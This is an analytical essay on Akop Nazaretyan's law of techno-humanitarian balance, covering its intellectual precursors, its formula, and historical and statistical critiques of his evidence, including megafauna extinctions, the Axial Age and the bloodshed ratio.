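# Techno-humanitarian imbalance: when technology outruns the institutions that restrain it

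## What the imbalance is and how to recognise it

Techno-humanitarian imbalance, or a "gap" for short, is a state in which a society can do more damage with its technology than its laws, institutions and morals can prevent. The idea comes from the Russian psychologist Akop Nazaretyan, who argued in *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes* (2009) that the more powerful a society's tools and weapons become, the better it must restrain behaviour to survive. He called this requirement techno-humanitarian balance.

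Nazaretyan uses "humanitarian" to mean relating to culture and the humanities, which is one sense of the Russian adjective *gumanitarny*. The word is awkward in English because it suggests famine relief and field hospitals. He contrasts "instrumental" intelligence, the ability to make and use tools, with "humanitarian" intelligence, the ability to live with them, and summarises the two as "force" and "wisdom".

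A residential street can show the idea on a small scale. Suppose that for decades only bicycles and a few local cars use it, and it has no speed limit because it doesn't need one. Then a parcel depot opens, and two hundred vans a day drive past the school gate, each able to do 100 kilometres an hour. The old habit of slowing down for a neighbour's child does little to restrain the van drivers, who live elsewhere and are paid by the parcel, so they lose money when they slow down. The street is in imbalance until somebody installs a crossing and enforces a speed limit.

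### Capability, restraint and pressure to deploy

Nazaretyan's formula for the balance weighs only two quantities against each other, restraint and technological power, but the street example suggests that there are three to distinguish.

Capability is what a technology can do, at what cost, and in how many hands. Two hundred fast vans are a hazard where one is only a nuisance, even though the engine is the same. A capable actor is a person, group or state able to cause a given harm with a given technology. If a technology's price falls and the number of capable actors grows, it can become more dangerous without any technical improvement.

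Restraint covers the laws, institutions, norms, technical safeguards and habits that keep a capability from being used destructively. Both a device that caps the van's speed and the driver's conscience count.

Pressure to deploy means the rewards for using a dangerous technology and the penalties for holding back, which can come from rivalry, profit or war. In the street example, it is the pay scheme. Nazaretyan writes at some length about societies drunk on success and eager for "small victorious wars", but he treats this appetite as a symptom of the gap, which people develop because they hold superior tools. That may often be right, but pressure can also arise independently of the gap. Two countries with identical arsenals and laws face different dangers if one has a hostile neighbour, and a depot that switches to hourly pay makes the street safer without changing the vans or the rules.

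### Where the idea comes from

The idea that technology outruns morals is much older than Nazaretyan's name for it. Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who had fought in the First World War, illustrated it in *Manhood of Humanity* (1921) with two series of numbers, one that doubles at each step (2, 4, 8, 16) and one that adds two (2, 4, 6, 8). By the tenth step, the first has reached 1,024 and the second 20. He argued that science and invention grow by doubling, because each invention makes further inventions easier. Law, ethics, economics and government grow only by adding, or at best by multiplying much more slowly, held back by tradition, cunning politicians and the vested interests that support them. Since a society needs both kinds of knowledge at once, strain builds until a war or revolution forces its institutions to catch up suddenly. The gap widens with every generation, so these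 upheavals should become more frequent and more violent.

Korzybski gives a reason to expect the gap to widen even if nobody behaves worse than before. But he measured neither series, and it is hard to say what unit would let jurisprudence go from 4 to 6. Twice as much knowledge also doesn't require twice as much restraint, since a chemist who learns twice as much does not become twice as dangerous. In Korzybski's scheme, war corrects the imbalance, because societies suffer terribly and then readjust. This makes him more pessimistic than Nazaretyan about peace but less so about survival.

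A year later the American sociologist William Ogburn replaced the number series with dates. He distinguished material culture (machines, buildings, raw materials) from adaptive culture (the customs and laws by which people adjust to material things). He called the delay between a change in the first and the matching change in the second a cultural lag. His most detailed case was industrial accidents in the United States. In an economy of farms and hand tools, accidents were few, and the common law of negligence, under which the injured person sued whoever was at fault, handled them tolerably well. Powered machinery made accidents common, by Ogburn's estimate between 1850 and 1870. But employers could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risks of the job, had also been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Of 902 injured workers in one New York study,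 397 received nothing and another 304 recovered less than half of what the injury had cost them. Most industrial states did not have laws providing compensation without a lawsuit until around 1915, and Ogburn put the lag at about half a century. Germany and Austria had passed such laws in the 1880s, so the American delay was largely avoidable.

This let historians measure the gap for each technology and the rule meant to restrain it. Ogburn also insisted on measuring the length of a lag separately from the harm it does, a distinction later writers have often lost. The weak point in his method is the starting date, which he had to infer from railway mileage, coal output and census tables. For dangerous technologies, lag can be measured more precisely as the time between the first credible warning or demonstration of a danger and a binding, enforced rule against it, since documents usually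 establish both dates.

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known explanation of why people who can see a lag coming still fail to prevent it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates his dilemma as a conflict between knowledge and control. While a technology is young, regulators could still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are plain, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist interference. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that once the need is apparent, change has become slow and expensive.

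Taken literally, the dilemma would make control impossible, and the law review article rejects that version on the historical record. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up later. They could do so partly because new machines often do harm in familiar ways, and chemists already know how exhaust from a new engine behaves. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma, yet the article counts civilian reactors among the successes. Even Chernobyl, with roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected later ones, had a lower toll than the estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal plants in 2010 alone. Reactors have been controllable partly because there are few of them and technically competent organisations run them. Control is harder for capabilities that are diffuse and loosely defined, or whose risks depend on how people choose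 to respond to them. Collingridge's dilemma therefore offers a reason why control is delayed, but his critics add that the strength of this effect depends heavily on how many people or organisations have the technology.

Legal scholars have studied this theme as the "pacing problem". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects work on the problem and adds the claim that law has been getting slower in absolute terms while technology accelerates. Its chapter on the legal evidence, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), attributes the slowdown to gridlocked legislatures, stalled agency rule-making and slow courts. As a result, some technologies fall under obsolete rules and others under none. For example, Congress tied clean-air deadlines to a specific ozone limit in the same statute that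 orders the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising that limit, so the rule would become obsolete once the limit changed. The volume's proposed remedies include laws that expire unless renewed, compulsory periodic reviews and specialised courts.

### When a slow law is dangerous

Not every outdated statute is a sign of imbalance. "There has always been a pacing problem," the bioethicist Wendell Wallach remarks in The Bridge (2018), and most of the time societies have coped with it, if clumsily.

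Some writers defend the delay. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it". On this view, general rules about fraud, injury and contract already apply to new machines, and judges can extend them case by case, while hasty special statutes tend to lock in early designs and protect the large firms that help to write them. Discussing bills on artificial intelligence in *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) similarly argues that lawmakers who rewrite the rules for every innovation risk getting them wrong, so waiting can be valuable.

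Much of this is persuasive. On the street with the vans, a parent can sue a reckless driver on the depot's first day, without new legislation. But the defence of general law assumes that money can compensate for the harm and that a court can reach whoever caused it. Damages can't make up for the destruction of a city, and a government at war won't appear in court as a defendant. Ogburn's accident case is a problem for Dickinson's argument even where both assumptions hold. Judges did adapt an existing general rule case by case, but their adaptations included the three defences that left many injured workers with little compensation.

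An observer can learn very little from the age of a statute without also knowing whether restraint as a whole is weak, counting norms, safeguards and general law along with special rules, and whether anybody has a reason to deploy the technology. An imbalance is dangerous only when restraint is weak and someone has a reason to act. Either condition alone is mostly harmless. Almost any adult could drop a brick from a motorway bridge, and not much physically stops them, but few do because they have nothing to gain. Airlines compete hard and their aircraft can kill hundreds of people at once, yet fatal accidents have declined for decades because designers build in redundant equipment and operators train, monitor and learn from small failures.

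How much pressure it takes to make a gap dangerous depends on how much a single use can destroy. Some people do drop the brick, and the result is a broken windscreen or, at worst, a few deaths. If a brick could level a city, one malicious person among millions would be reason enough to worry. This possibility is at the centre of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

### Three strengths of the claim

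The claim that technology has outrun wisdom can mean several things, and evidence for a modest version of it does not necessarily support a dramatic one.

The weak form is the claim that gaps raise the risk of serious harm. This is close to common sense, and Ogburn's half-century of industrial accidents fits it well, but it could still be false. To test it, researchers could score many societies on capability, restraint and pressure without knowing what happened next. It would count against the claim if, among societies with similar technology and under similar pressure, those with weak restraint suffered no more disasters than the others. The scoring has to be blind to outcomes because anyone who infers the gap from the disaster will find a gap behind every disaster.

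In the strong form of the claim, a gap that goes uncorrected destroys the society. Nazaretyan comes close to this when he writes that the society usually falls victim to its own uncompensated power. A society that lived for a long time with a wide gap, under real pressure, and neither closed the gap nor collapsed would be evidence against him. Industrial America is a partial example. Ogburn estimated, by projecting a later accident rate backwards, that some 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910, yet the country grew richer and more populous throughout. Each accident killed a few people at most, so the country could absorb the losses and take fifty years to find a remedy. Such late correction works only where the damage accumulates slowly and stays reversible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says much the same of pollution, where catching up late counts as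 success only if the environment can recover.

A fair test of the strong form has to rule out two easy defences. A defender can always reply "not yet" unless the claim comes with a time limit. Nazaretyan also holds that invasions and epidemics usually finished off societies that had already undermined themselves, which would let him count almost any destruction from outside as self-destruction. To use that argument, he needs evidence that the society was already in decay before the invasion or epidemic.

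The historical form of the claim is that every society that survived a gap did so by closing it. Nazaretyan describes a process of selection that discarded societies unable to adapt to the power of their tools, though he concedes that the universality of the pattern "remains hypothetical". The historical form follows from the strong form, because if uncorrected gaps always destroy societies, any society that survived one must have corrected it. A single survivor that never did would refute both. The historical form still claims less, since it only describes the record and could be true by chance. Under the strong form, the gap itself caused the destruction and will do so again.

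Treating pressure and restraint as separate factors helps identify societies that survived a danger without any change in their laws or morals. The danger might have passed because a rival collapsed, the ammunition ran out, or the technology stopped being profitable. Nazaretyan's two-term formula doesn't account for such cases, so a historian who relies on it will be tempted to credit a moral advance that never took place.

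### Four questions for every case

Muskets, poison gas and refrigerants have little in common as objects. Four questions make their histories comparable:

1. Who could use the technology, and at what cost?
2. What restrained them?
3. What favoured use?
4. What happened?

The first question is about capability, and a good answer covers how destructive the technology is, what it costs and how many actors can use it. The question about restraint should cover habits and technical safeguards as well as law. It should also establish whether anyone could check that the parties obeyed, because a treaty that nobody can verify may restrain very little. The question about what favoured use covers profit, rivalry and fear, including the fear that an opponent will move first. The question about the outcome covers how long a binding rule took to arrive, if one did, and whether people stopped because of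 that rule or for some other reason.

The answers on capability, restraint and pressure should be based on what people at the time could have known, as far as the evidence allows. Survival does not prove that restraint was adequate, just as a year without accidents on a street does not prove that the vans were driving slowly.

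## Nazaretyan's law of techno-humanitarian balance

Nazaretyan introduced his law to English-speaking readers in *Power and Wisdom* (2003) and argued for it at greater length in the 2009 paper. To explain how humans have survived despite ever deadlier tools and ever more crowded settlements, he starts with animals.

### From animal inhibitions to culture

The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz held that heavily armed animals have strong inhibitions against killing their own kind. A wolf can kill another wolf with a few bites, so evolution favoured wolves that stop when a rival submits. Doves can do each other little harm in the wild and need no such inhibition. Nazaretyan likens our ancestors to the doves. They were apes with weak natural weapons and correspondingly weak inhibitions when they began to make stone choppers about two and a half million years ago. He describes the result as "doves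 with hawk's beaks", an image the anthropologist Andrey Korotayev repeats in a generally sympathetic *Book review* (2008) of Nazaretyan's Russian monograph.

On this account, most of the early toolmaking groups killed themselves off, and the few that survived had found a substitute for the missing instinct, which Nazaretyan thinks was a neurotic fear of the dead. People who expected the dead to come back for revenge had a reason not to kill each other. *Fear of the Dead as a Factor in Social Self-Organization* (2005) cites as evidence corpses that mourners tied up, burned or dismembered, and early signs of care for the disabled. From then on, culture had to restrain violence in place of instinct, and the restraint had to grow stronger whenever weapons improved.

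Zoologists have since undermined Lorenz's premise by finding that lions kill each other more often, relative to their numbers, than humans do. Nazaretyan reports this finding himself and argues that if crowded, armed humans kill less than lions, something other than instinct must be restraining them. That inference is fair, but the finding also undermines his starting point. If strong inhibitions don't keep killing rare among lions, it is doubtful that there was ever a natural balance for the first tools to upset.

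There is also very little physical evidence of the first crisis. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017), Nazaretyan writes that the toolmakers of Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania used to crush one another's skulls with choppers. The archaeologist Leonid Vishnyatsky reviewed the skeletal evidence in *The Origins of Homo Bellicosus* (2021) and found no reliable weapon injuries on australopithecines. The dents in their skulls seem to come from predators' teeth and other natural causes. Every case he lists from the rest of the Lower Palaeolithic is disputed. The oldest secure cases are two Neanderthals who were probably speared and who both lived for months afterwards. Secure cases become much more frequent only in the last few thousand years of the Palaeolithic, more than two million years after the first choppers. Bones this old are rare and badly preserved, so prolonged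 killing might have left no trace, but without that evidence Nazaretyan's first crisis is a conjecture.

### The formula

Nazaretyan condenses the law into one equation:

S = f₁(R) / f₂(T)

S is internal sustainability, a society's ability to avoid catastrophes of its own making. R is the quality of its cultural regulation, which is roughly what "restraint" means here, and T is its technological potential. The functions f₁ and f₂ convert R and T into numbers that can be meaningfully divided. If T grows while R stays the same, S falls.

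In a companion equation, external sustainability, the ability to withstand outside shocks, rises with technology (T). Nazaretyan's evidence is that natural disasters in technologically advanced countries tend to destroy more property but kill fewer people. Better technology should therefore protect a society against drought and raiders while leaving it more vulnerable to its own leaders' mistakes, and a growing share of crises should be man-made over the centuries.

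An invented fishing village scores 8 for regulation (R) and 4 for technology (T). In this example, both functions leave the scores unchanged, and the fish stock holds as long as S stays above 1. The village is safe at first because S is 8/4, or 2. Then the fishers buy engines and nylon nets, which raise T to 16. S drops to 0.5, and the stock will collapse unless the villagers raise R above 16, perhaps by agreeing on closed seasons and paying a warden. The engines also help boats outrun storms, so the village is safer from the weather even though its own fishing now threatens it.

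The crisis depends on the choice of f₂. Fish get harder to find as they grow scarce, so perhaps four times the gear does only twice the damage, and f₂ should be the square root of T. S then falls from 4 to 2, and the same engines cause no crisis. Only catch records could show which function is right. Nazaretyan conceded in 2009 that the functions and the methods of measurement were still "under consideration", and in 2017 he printed the same equation with the functions still undefined.

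The scale of R is a worse problem, because nobody knows what eight units of cultural regulation would be. The equation fits whether or not the fish survive the new engines, because a historian can conclude afterwards that the village's regulation was at least 17 if they survive and too low if they disappear.

Nazaretyan named three ingredients of R: the complexity of a society's organisation, the complexity of the information in its culture, and the cognitive complexity of its average member, which is roughly how many independent considerations a person uses to judge a situation. Researchers could in principle measure all three before knowing the outcome, which would remove the circularity. But none of the three is the same as restraint, since a general staff planning an invasion is also a complex organisation full of people who can weigh many considerations at once. Complexity also tends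 to raise T, because complex societies build more complicated weapons.

The equation allows a society to save itself by lowering T as well as by raising R. But Nazaretyan thinks that giving up a technology has only ever worked locally and temporarily, and that societies recover by learning to live with more powerful tools. He also dismisses calls for nuclear disarmament as mostly counterproductive rhetoric, a claim that the equation does not support and that Korotayev calls "a very risky statement".

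### The mood before a crisis

Nazaretyan was a psychologist, and the most distinctive part of his theory describes how people behave once their technology has outgrown their restraint. Their early successes bring them few losses. By his figures, European armies lost 106,000 soldiers in all the colonial wars of the nineteenth century, while millions of the people they fought died. Such easy success gives people a sense of omnipotence, and their needs and ambitions grow as fast as they are satisfied. They come to see the world as an inexhaustible stock of resources. Eventually they seek "small victorious wars" against new opponents who will resist just enough to make victory enjoyable. The phrase is usually attributed to Vyacheslav Plehve, the Russian interior minister, shortly before Russia's 1904 war with Japan, which Russia lost.

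Thinking gets simpler at the same time. Nazaretyan bases this on two findings from laboratory psychology. Strong motivation helps people with simple tasks but hinders them with complicated ones, so excitement may help a sprinter but hinder a negotiator. Experiments by the Russian psychologist Viktor Petrenko also suggest that emotional tension reduces cognitive complexity. Someone who would normally judge a neighbouring country by its wealth, honesty and music may, when agitated, see only a friend or an enemy. Cognitive complexity is one component of R, so regulation falls just when rising T requires more of it.

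The last step is based on an argument by the American sociologist James Davies that revolutions tend to follow periods of improvement. Expectations rise with living standards and keep rising after a lost war or a growing population stops the improvement. People feel humiliated when their lives fall short of these expectations, and they look for someone to blame. If they can't direct their aggression abroad, they turn it on each other.

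This account is richer than the equation, and it predicts that an observer should be able to diagnose a coming crisis from public moods while the economic signs are still good. Nazaretyan himself diagnosed these symptoms in Western politics after the Cold War. He does not count the booms and easy victories that no disaster followed, which a proper test would also require.

His main illustration, photographs of happy crowds in Petrograd, Berlin, Vienna and Paris in August 1914, is also weaker than it looks. Historians who examined other sources, such as Jeffrey Verhey in *The Spirit of 1914*, found that enthusiasm in Germany was largely confined to students and the urban middle class, while many workers and farmers were frightened. German generals pressed for war partly because they feared Russia would be stronger in a few years, and that fear is far from a sense of omnipotence.

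### Big-game hunters

Nazaretyan identifies seven great crises that humanity survived by transforming itself. In his account, they led to the first human cultures, the Upper Palaeolithic, farming, cities, the Axial Age, industry and the present information age. He thinks people overcame a crisis where it struck a large region with many different cultures, because the solution usually came from marginal groups that the others had despised.

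The crisis that preceded farming began with better hunting. People of the Upper Palaeolithic dug pit traps and invented spear-throwers and the bow, which let them kill the strongest animals in a herd, and far more animals than they could eat. According to Nazaretyan, each of their mammoth-bone houses in Siberia used the bones of 30 to 40 adult mammoths. Up to 90 per cent of large animal species died out, tribes fought over what was left, and the human population of the middle latitudes shrank. Some tribes responded by planting crops and herding animals. Farming required people to bury grain and feed animals they could have eaten, for a later reward, and warriors learned that they gained more by taxing farmers than by killing them.

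The claim about the animals has held up fairly well. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived. They find little support for climate as a major cause, because the losses came at different times on different continents and overwhelmingly affected large animals, and because diverse large animals had persisted through at least 30 million years of changing climate. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023) used genetic evidence to reconstruct the past numbers of 139 surviving large species and found declines in 91 per cent of them. The declines became universal between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which fits the spread of modern humans better than it fits the climate.

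Nazaretyan overstated the case, however, when he wrote that overkill "hardly has an alternative". Cardini (2025) notes in *Destructive by nature?* that sites connecting people with the remains of the extinct animals are rare, and two recent modelling studies reached opposite conclusions about whether climate or humans caused the extinctions. Another review, *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, still gives environmental change a role because it affected how vulnerable the animals were. The causes may have combined, but Cardini points out that humans would still be decisive if the animals would otherwise have survived the warming, as most had survived earlier ones.

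Nazaretyan's favourite proof is Wrangel Island, off northern Siberia. Mammoths survived there until about 4,000 years ago and, he writes, vanished when people arrived. Their long survival suggests that distance from hunters helped. But *Excess of genomic defects in a woolly mammoth on Wrangel island* describes an isolated population of roughly 300 animals that had accumulated harmful mutations. The earliest known human camp on the island also seems to be a few centuries younger than the last mammoths.

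The extinction of the mammoths supports the law only if the hunters endangered themselves and then saved themselves by changing, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Nazaretyan gives no source for his claim that the human population fell, and archaeologists generally find that it grew as the ice retreated. There is also a rival explanation for farming. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the ice-age climate was too dry and erratic for agriculture, which became practical only when the climate stabilized. By Nazaretyan's own dates, the extinctions in Eurasia peaked about 20,000 years ago, some 8,000 years before the first farms.

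Australia is the most awkward case for Nazaretyan's law. It lost almost all its large animals, and the 2009 paper includes it among the places where extinctions followed the arrival of the first humans. Yet the same paper states that Aboriginal Australians kept their Palaeolithic way of life because they never reached the Upper Palaeolithic crisis. If hunters destroyed the continent's large animals, their descendants lived by foraging for another 40,000 years or so without the transformation the law requires. A defender could answer that they developed other restraints, such as customary limits on hunting and careful use of fire. That may be true, but then the law no longer explains why anybody took up farming.

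Farming did not obviously make people gentler either. Nazaretyan welcomed a 2001 genetic finding that most Europeans descend from local hunters, because it implied that farming had spread by persuasion. Ancient DNA has since overturned that finding by showing that migrants from Anatolia brought farming to most of Europe and largely replaced the hunters. Vishnyatsky counted human bones with stone or bone weapon points still stuck in them. He found nine from the final Palaeolithic, about twice as many from the Mesolithic that followed, and more than four times as many again from the Neolithic. The count doesn't measure the rate of killing, because there were more people in the Neolithic and they left more graves, but it doesn't support the idea that farming ended a period of widespread killing.

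### Iron weapons and the Axial Age

Iron is a better argument because it depends on price. Nazaretyan describes bronze weapons as expensive, heavy and fragile, so kings fought with small professional armies. Iron appeared in the Middle East in the twelfth and eleventh centuries BC and was cheap enough to arm the whole male population. The number of fighters grew, but their commanders kept the values of the bronze era, when armies usually killed their prisoners and rulers boasted to their gods about how many they had killed. Battles became so bloody, he argues, that they threatened the survival of the most advanced states.

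The solution was a moral revolution. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers noticed that Confucius, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets and the Greek philosophers all lived within a few centuries of one another, and called the period from about 800 to 200 BC the Axial Age. He could not explain the coincidence, but Nazaretyan explains it as the response to iron. Conscience began to replace the fear of gods, and Aeschylus wrote *The Persians*, a tragedy that presents a Greek victory from the losing side. Commanders started to judge success by whether they achieved their aim, and when the Persian king Cyrus took Babylon in 539 BC, he announced that he had come to protect its people and gods from their bad king.

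The chronology fails in China. Confucius died in 479 BC, when Chinese soldiers still fought mostly with bronze, and nearly all the weapons found with the Terracotta Army, buried more than two and a half centuries later, are bronze too. The moral revolution there can't have been a response to iron weapons. In the Middle East iron did come first, but the Axial thinkers followed several centuries later, and Nazaretyan has no casualty figures to show that states were running out of men in the meantime.

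The change in warfare is just as doubtful. About a thousand years before the iron age, Rimush, a king of Akkad in Mesopotamia, was already boasting of thousands of slain enemies in his inscriptions. The Axial Age did not end such boasting. The state of Qin promoted soldiers by the number of heads they brought back, and a Roman writer recorded a rule that a general could celebrate a triumph only if he had killed 5,000 enemies in one battle. Cyrus's proclamation was shrewd politics and followed a form that Babylonians already knew.

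Many historians also doubt that there was a single Axial Age. Daniel Mullins and colleagues (2018) used Seshat, a large database of historical societies, to look for Axial traits, such as moral rules that bind rulers as well as subjects. They found the traits across Africa, Europe and Asia hundreds and sometimes thousands of years before the proposed Axial Age. Nicolas Baumard and colleagues (2015), who accept that something new happened in this period, found that affluence predicts the new moralising religions better than political complexity does. If they are right, people may have taken up self-restraint because they were comfortable, which is nearly the opposite of Nazaretyan's explanation.

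### Circularity, survivorship and selection

Both cases are circular in the same way as the fishing village example. Nazaretyan infers from the crisis that restraint was too weak, and from people's survival that it improved. He replies that the bloodshed ratio provides independent evidence, because if restraint has grown, violent deaths per head should have fallen even as weapons improved. This prediction is testable, but it concerns humanity as a whole over thousands of years. A falling global ratio would not show that any particular society collapsed because its R was too low.

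The concept is also easy to broaden because it has no fixed scale. In *Contemporary sociobiological crisis as techno-humanitarian disbalance* (2014), the philosopher Anton Zhelnin widens "humanitarian" from moral regulation to all of human nature, including biology. This lets him count stress, disturbed sleep and information overload as symptoms of imbalance. These may be serious problems, but a concept broad enough to include both insomnia and genocide is of little use for predicting either.

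Survivorship bias is a separate problem for the law. In *The Polyfurcation Century* (2018), Nazaretyan writes that history "was continued by those who managed to balance" their values with their technologies. Historians know most about the societies that lasted, but those societies may have lasted by luck. Suppose each of the seven crises had destroyed half of all societies at random. About one in 128 would have survived all seven, and the survivors' historians might credit their ancestors' wisdom.

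Nazaretyan can fairly answer that he also studies societies that perished, and that luck would not make restraint grow from one crisis to the next. This answer would succeed if someone measured restraint independently, in both the societies that failed and those that survived. To support his claim that most fallen societies had already undermined themselves, he would need a list of societies that he had not chosen for their dramatic endings.

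Nazaretyan's account of how selection could produce restraint differs between two versions of the argument. In the 2009 paper, anxious individuals had the advantage, while in a parallel version, *On the Mechanisms of Moral Development in Evolutionary Historical Psychology*, the advantage went to groups in which such individuals prevailed. The difference matters because a person too frightened to kill a rival may lose food and mates to someone who isn't, even if the whole group benefits from the fear. Biologists have long been sceptical of group selection because individuals die and reproduce much faster than groups do, so selfish traits usually spread within a group before the group can fail. Culture weakens this objection because people copy their neighbours and punish those who break the rules, which keeps each group fairly uniform, and because a struggling society can adopt a rival's customs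 without dying out.

However, competition between societies may reward power rather than restraint, as Andrew Bard Schmookler argues in *The Parable of the Tribes*. If one tribe in a valley turns to conquest, its neighbours must submit, flee, arm themselves or be destroyed, and in each case the conqueror's methods spread. The two theories are compatible if successful societies keep peace among their own members but remain dangerous to outsiders, and Nazaretyan himself concedes that communities have always limited internal violence by uniting against a common enemy. But that kind of restraint is of little use against weapons that threaten everyone. Nazaretyan's mechanism also needs many separate societies, so that some can fail while others survive. If a civilisation that covers the planet fails, there is no other to carry on.

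### Better people or better institutions

Nazaretyan believes that culture has caught up before and might do so again. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt it can do so unaided. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about their relatives and the near future, barely respond to the difference between a thousand victims and a million, and feel less responsible for harm they cause jointly with many others. Harming is also easier than helping, since a driver can kill several people in a second but can rarely save as many. As knowledge spreads, more people become capable of serious harm, and moral education works too slowly to keep pace. They therefore want research into biomedical moral enhancement, such as drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of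 justice, to supplement education and law.

Some critics object to the goal. The philosopher John Harris argued that people who could not choose to do wrong would lose a freedom that gives morality its value. Others think Persson and Savulescu are trying to change the wrong thing. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), point out that people with the same evolved brains have both kept slaves and abolished slavery. Their circumstances and institutions changed, so reformers should work on those. Persson and Savulescu can reply that institutions depend on the people who run and vote for them, and that short-sighted voters will not pay to prevent a distant disaster such as climate change.

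That reply has some force, but it applies equally to their own proposal, since the same short-sighted voters would have to approve and fund moral enhancement. Institutions also have a better record, because they can restrain people without making them more moral. For example, a factory inspector with the power to close a factory can restrain even an unkind owner. Where a single person can do enormous damage, neither remedy is enough alone. A drug that reformed 999 of every 1,000 would-be mass murderers would still leave one, who would be unlikely to volunteer for treatment.

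In *The Techno-Humanitarian Balance and Modernity*, Alieksieieva and Bogachevska (2020) test a model based on Nazaretyan's hypothesis against one based on the work of Nick Bostrom and other transhumanists, who favour using technology to enhance human beings. They read Nazaretyan as treating technology as foreign to human nature and therefore in need of restraint, and the transhumanists as treating it as part of human nature. They conclude that the test "proved the effectiveness" of Bostrom's model.

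It is hard to see what the test could have measured, because their summary lists comparison, modelling, analysis and synthesis as methods but names no sample of societies, no outcome and no result that would have counted against either model. Whether technology belongs to human nature is a question of definition, so evidence about what happened to particular societies could not settle it. The pairing is also odd, since Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is also that technology may outrun the means of controlling it. Comparing ideas can be useful, but this comparison does not test Nazaretyan's law.

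## Whether deadlier weapons have meant fewer violent deaths

If Nazaretyan's law is right, the share of people who die violently should not have risen as weapons improved. In *The Educational Potential of Synergetrics* (2014), Nazaretyan stresses how surprising this would be. He estimates that the energy people can release at will grew by 12 or 13 orders of magnitude from the stone axe to the nuclear warhead, yet the human population multiplied.

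### The bloodshed ratio

To test the prediction, Nazaretyan devised the bloodshed ratio, which divides deliberate killings in a century by the number of people counted as living in it:

Bloodshed ratio = (war deaths + deaths from repression + everyday killings) / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)

The three values of p are the population at the beginning, middle and end of the century. Adding them is a rough way of counting three generations.

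The three populations for the twentieth century add up to about 10.1 billion. In the 2009 paper, Nazaretyan estimates that international and civil wars killed 100 to 120 million people, including indirect victims, or 1.0 to 1.2 per cent of that sum. He says repression and everyday violence each killed about as many as war did, which makes the total 300 to 360 million deaths, or 3.0 to 3.6 per cent. But he gives the total as "up to 4–5 %", which would require 400 to 500 million deaths.

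In the 2014 article, Nazaretyan writes that everyday killings have always made up most violent deaths, which would close the gap. If they were at least half, the total would come to 400 million or more. But 200 million everyday killings in a century would mean a murder rate of about 65 per 100,000 people a year, more than ten times today's global rate. Even the 100 million implied by the 2009 paper would mean a rate of about 32, typical of late medieval Europe. Both figures look much too high, and correcting them would help Nazaretyan's argument by lowering the modern ratio.

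His comparison with the nineteenth century has the opposite problem. He divides 35 million war deaths by 3 billion people and gets about the same share as for the twentieth century. But his own formula gives 3.8 billion people, since world population was roughly 1 billion in 1800, 1.2 billion in 1850 and 1.6 billion in 1900. The table applies the formula to his war deaths for the world and for Europe, using approximate populations.

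| | War deaths | Sum of three populations | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 19th century | 35 million | 3.8 billion | 0.9% |
| World, 20th century | 100–120 million | 10.1 billion | 1.0–1.2% |
| Europe, 19th century | 5.5 million | 0.9 billion | 0.6% |
| Europe, 20th century | over 70 million | 1.7 billion | over 4% |

The world's share rose slightly, and Europe's rose more than sixfold while Europeans had some of the most advanced weapons. Nazaretyan knows that European deaths rose sharply and treats this as one of his crises, in which he expects the ratio to jump before falling again. The rise is consistent with his theory, but he never says how long a rise could last before it counted as evidence against the theory.

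The formula also overstates the share of people who died violently in the distant past. A country with a steady population of 1,000 and 40 births a year, a common rate before industry, has 5,000 inhabitants over a century, the original 1,000 and 4,000 born later. The formula counts only 3,000. If 50 of them die violently, the true share is 1 per cent, but the formula gives 1.7 per cent. The error is slight for the twentieth century, because people lived longer and the population grew quickly. Some of any long-run decline in the ratio is therefore an artefact of the method.

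For earlier centuries the evidence is thinner, and at least one of Nazaretyan's figures is badly wrong. He writes, without giving a source, that the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) killed 80 to 90 per cent of adult men in Central Europe. Historians usually estimate that the Holy Roman Empire lost between 15 and 35 per cent of its whole population, and Peter Wilson, who wrote a standard history of the war, favours the lower end. A few territories, such as Pomerania, lost about half their people, partly because many fled. Adult men were perhaps a quarter of the population, so if nearly all of them had died, they alone would account for most of the historians' total, but plague and hunger killed women and children too. Disease caused most of the deaths, so the ratio for this war also depends on whether a death from plague counts as a deliberate killing.

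### Violence before states

The best-known case for a long decline in the rate of violent death comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Pinker collected archaeologists' counts from 21 prehistoric sites, where the share of skeletons with signs of violent death ranged from zero to 60 per cent and averaged about 15. Anthropologists' records of hunter-gatherers gave a similar average, and those of small farming societies a higher one. Pinker attributes about 3 per cent of all deaths in the twentieth century to wars, genocides and man-made famines. Nazaretyan cites a similar comparison, in which the Soviet Union was the only country in the Second World War to lose a larger share of its people than Aboriginal Australian tribes usually lost in their own wars.

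The prehistoric average is uncertain. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson went through Pinker's list and found sites that appeared twice and others with only one victim. A mass grave may also record a single week of unusual violence rather than the normal rate. Ethnographic evidence is difficult to use because many of the societies studied had already met colonists, with their guns, diseases and land seizures. But skeletons can also understate violence, because many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. The figures range from none to 60 per cent, so it is doubtful that prehistoric violence had one typical level.

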